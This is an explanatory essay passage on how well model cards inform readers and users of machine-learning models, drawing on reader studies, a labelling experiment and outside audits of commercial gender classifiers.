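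Even a large, consistent increase in downloads wouldn't show that people were choosing better. Suppose a toxicity detector works well in English and badly in German, and 50 developers download it when it has no card. The table shows what might happen with two different cards.

| Planned use | No card | Card that only praises the model | Card that warns about German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English comments | 30 | 39 | 35 |
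| German comments | 20 | 26 | 2 |
| Total downloads | 50 | 65 | 37 |

The card full of praise raises downloads by 30%, so more people end up with a detector that will fail them. The honest card cuts downloads by 26%, mostly because people learn from it that the detector won't suit them. To tell whether a card helped, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted the model for and check whether it worked. They would also need to know whether people had read the card, since a longer page might just be easier to find in a search.

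Comparisons between popular and unpopular models have the same weakness, and they also don't show whether documentation led to popularity or followed it. *Learning From the Best* found sections on intended use, limitations or risks in 12 of 18 popular cards. Such sections may attract users, but teams whose models are already popular also have more reason to write them.

### Understanding it

Even people who read a model card may misunderstand what the model does. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed an ordinary Hugging Face card to 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no formal training in the field. The card described a model that classified sentences as positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly say what it did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook the name of the training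 dataset for the model. Part of the problem was that the developers had fine-tuned an existing model, so readers had to combine information from two cards.

Crisan and colleagues then demonstrated an interactive card. Readers could type their own sentences, disagree with the model's output, upload data, and see results for particular groups, with a warning when a group was very small. Eighteen of the 20 participants found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

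The comparison somewhat favoured the new card, because everyone saw it second and after a demonstration. Much of the improvement also had little to do with interaction. Analysts liked the plain language, the short list of essentials at the top, and the definitions, all of which a developer could put on an ordinary card. But only the new card let them check the developer's account by typing in sentences. One analyst said of looking for information, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds", so the order of information on a card matters a good deal.

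*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of readers, designed and tested a one-page document similar to a model card. The card summarised an AI system's data, accuracy, benefits and risks, and gave details of where to complain. The study compared it with a full report containing the same kinds of information. The 235 American participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. They read about two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. Each participant read a card about one system and a report about the other, and after each wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

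Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

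Members of the public with the card wrote better emails than experts with the report. This is good evidence that a short, well-designed document helps people use the information in it. However, emails scored higher for covering risks, remedies and benefits, which the card set out in labelled boxes. The researchers didn't judge whether supporting or opposing the system was the right decision.

Shortening a card has drawbacks too. Some participants found the one-page version too simple for a complex decision. Bogucka and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less. Lower trust may be appropriate if the model is bad.

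One solution is to offer two versions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents the same test records in a summary mode for regulators and other non-technical readers, and in a research mode with details of the method. The summary might state, for example, that nobody documented how the testers had prompted the model. People interviewed about the design generally liked it. Practitioners in a small pilot for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) also preferred a reorganised card for understanding a model quickly, though the paper warns against treating this as proof that they would work better with it. These preferences are weaker evidence than the answers to Crisan and colleagues' simple question about what the model did, which almost half of their analysts got wrong.

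### Being able to act

An engineer who learns that a detector often flags harmless comments about gay people can raise the threshold, add human review or choose another model. Warnings are often too vague to guide such decisions. The analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study could do little with the sections on ethics and unintended uses, even on the interactive card. One asked how anyone would know which uses were unintended. Another at first thought "bias" was a technical term for how closely a model fits its training data, rather than a reference to discrimination.

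People whom a model judges have fewer options than its users. Someone whose comment disappears from a newspaper's website usually doesn't know which detector scored it, let alone where to find the card. Caroline Sinders, a researcher of online harassment, proposes a test of transparency with such people in mind in New Public's *When can we call machine learning 'transparent'*, published in 2022. It has three parts:

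- Legibility: most audiences can understand the system.
- Auditability: outsiders can understand a process or a piece of data well enough to request changes or give feedback.
- "Impact-ability": people can influence decisions about the system and see what came of it.

Sinders applied these ideas to Perspective. By 2022 its website had model cards, case studies and a fuller explanation of toxicity, which Sinders welcomed. But a reader who couldn't program still had almost no way to tell what the model did well or badly, and the case studies didn't explain what had gone wrong when publishers used it.

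The website's demonstration had changed too. In 2019 it rated the single word "Muslims" as more than 80% likely to be toxic. The later version hid ratings below a certain level, and it showed none for "I am a Muslim". Sinders counts this as an improvement, and it did spare visitors an insulting result. It also made the demonstration less useful for auditing, because visitors could no longer compare sentences that scored below the cut-off, for example to see whether a harmless sentence about Muslims scored higher than one about Christians.

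Influence is the hardest part of the test for a card to pass. The 2019 format includes an address for questions, but fewer than half of the documents that Bhat and colleagues checked had contact information, and an address doesn't oblige anyone to reply. Google answered Sinders's enquiry only after the article appeared, with a list of links, most of which Sinders had already read. A card could do better by including a dated list of reported faults and what the developer did about each one.

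This may be too much to expect of a document that Mitchell and colleagues meant to be one or two pages long. A complaints process needs staff and authority, whatever the card contains. But they also hoped that affected people would use cards to pursue remedies, and Sinders's third requirement covers what those people would need.

### Acting on it

Erlei and colleagues tested whether people make good use of simple, true information. Participants did rounds of tasks, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake. In each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. One group had no information about the systems. Another could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which affected how well the system would do on new cases. A third could see both.

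Without information, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Accuracy labels didn't change how often people used AI, but helped them choose much better systems. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

The researchers tested full information only in the market with the most bad systems. People there understood the labels well enough to avoid the bad systems and pick a good one, but they relied on it too little. They handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had always used a good system.

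So information about quality can change what people do, but the labels in this experiment were much easier to use than a model card. They showed only one or two scores, they appeared when people were making their choice, and the researchers had made sure they were accurate. A developer could copy the first two features by putting a few key error rates at the top of the card, where people decide whether to download the model.

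### What outside audits achieved

The clearest case of published error rates leading to better models came from a test of commercial gender classifiers, not from a model card. In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and published them two months later with the companies' names. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In August 2018, Buolamwini repeated the test with Deborah Raji, who also co-wrote the model card paper, and they added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap between the error rates for the worst-served and best-served groups, in percentage points.

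| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 points at the three named companies, and their overall error rates also fell. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the original study when they announced their updates, so the audit probably influenced those updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they might have been improving at the same pace. The companies may also have improved more on this kind of photograph than on others. The test covered only gender classification. A later US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and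 African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

In their defence of OpenAI's card, Rodriguez and colleagues write that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition, and they link to this follow-up as evidence. It supports a narrower claim, because the companies did not choose the test or the photographs and could not withhold the results. Each company and the press could also see rivals' figures in the same table. A developer who writes a model card controls all of this. Model cards also can't have caused the improvement, because the second test took place five months before Mitchell and colleagues presented the format.

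Defenders of cards can reply that Mitchell and colleagues always described the card as one tool among several, including outside audits, and that it makes an audit easier. A card that lists the version, the threshold, the test data and the error rates for each group gives outsiders specific claims to check and shows them which groups the developer left out. For example, because IBM had disclosed the confidence threshold for its 3.46% figure, the outside researchers could explain why their own result was so much worse, and customers could work out which figure applied to them.

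This is a sound argument for detailed cards, though auditors with access to a model can often manage without them, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Outsiders don't have that access to most detectors of child sexual abuse images, so they can't check the claims in a card. Secure evaluation servers would let them do so, and the people running the servers could use the card to decide which groups and kinds of image to test first.
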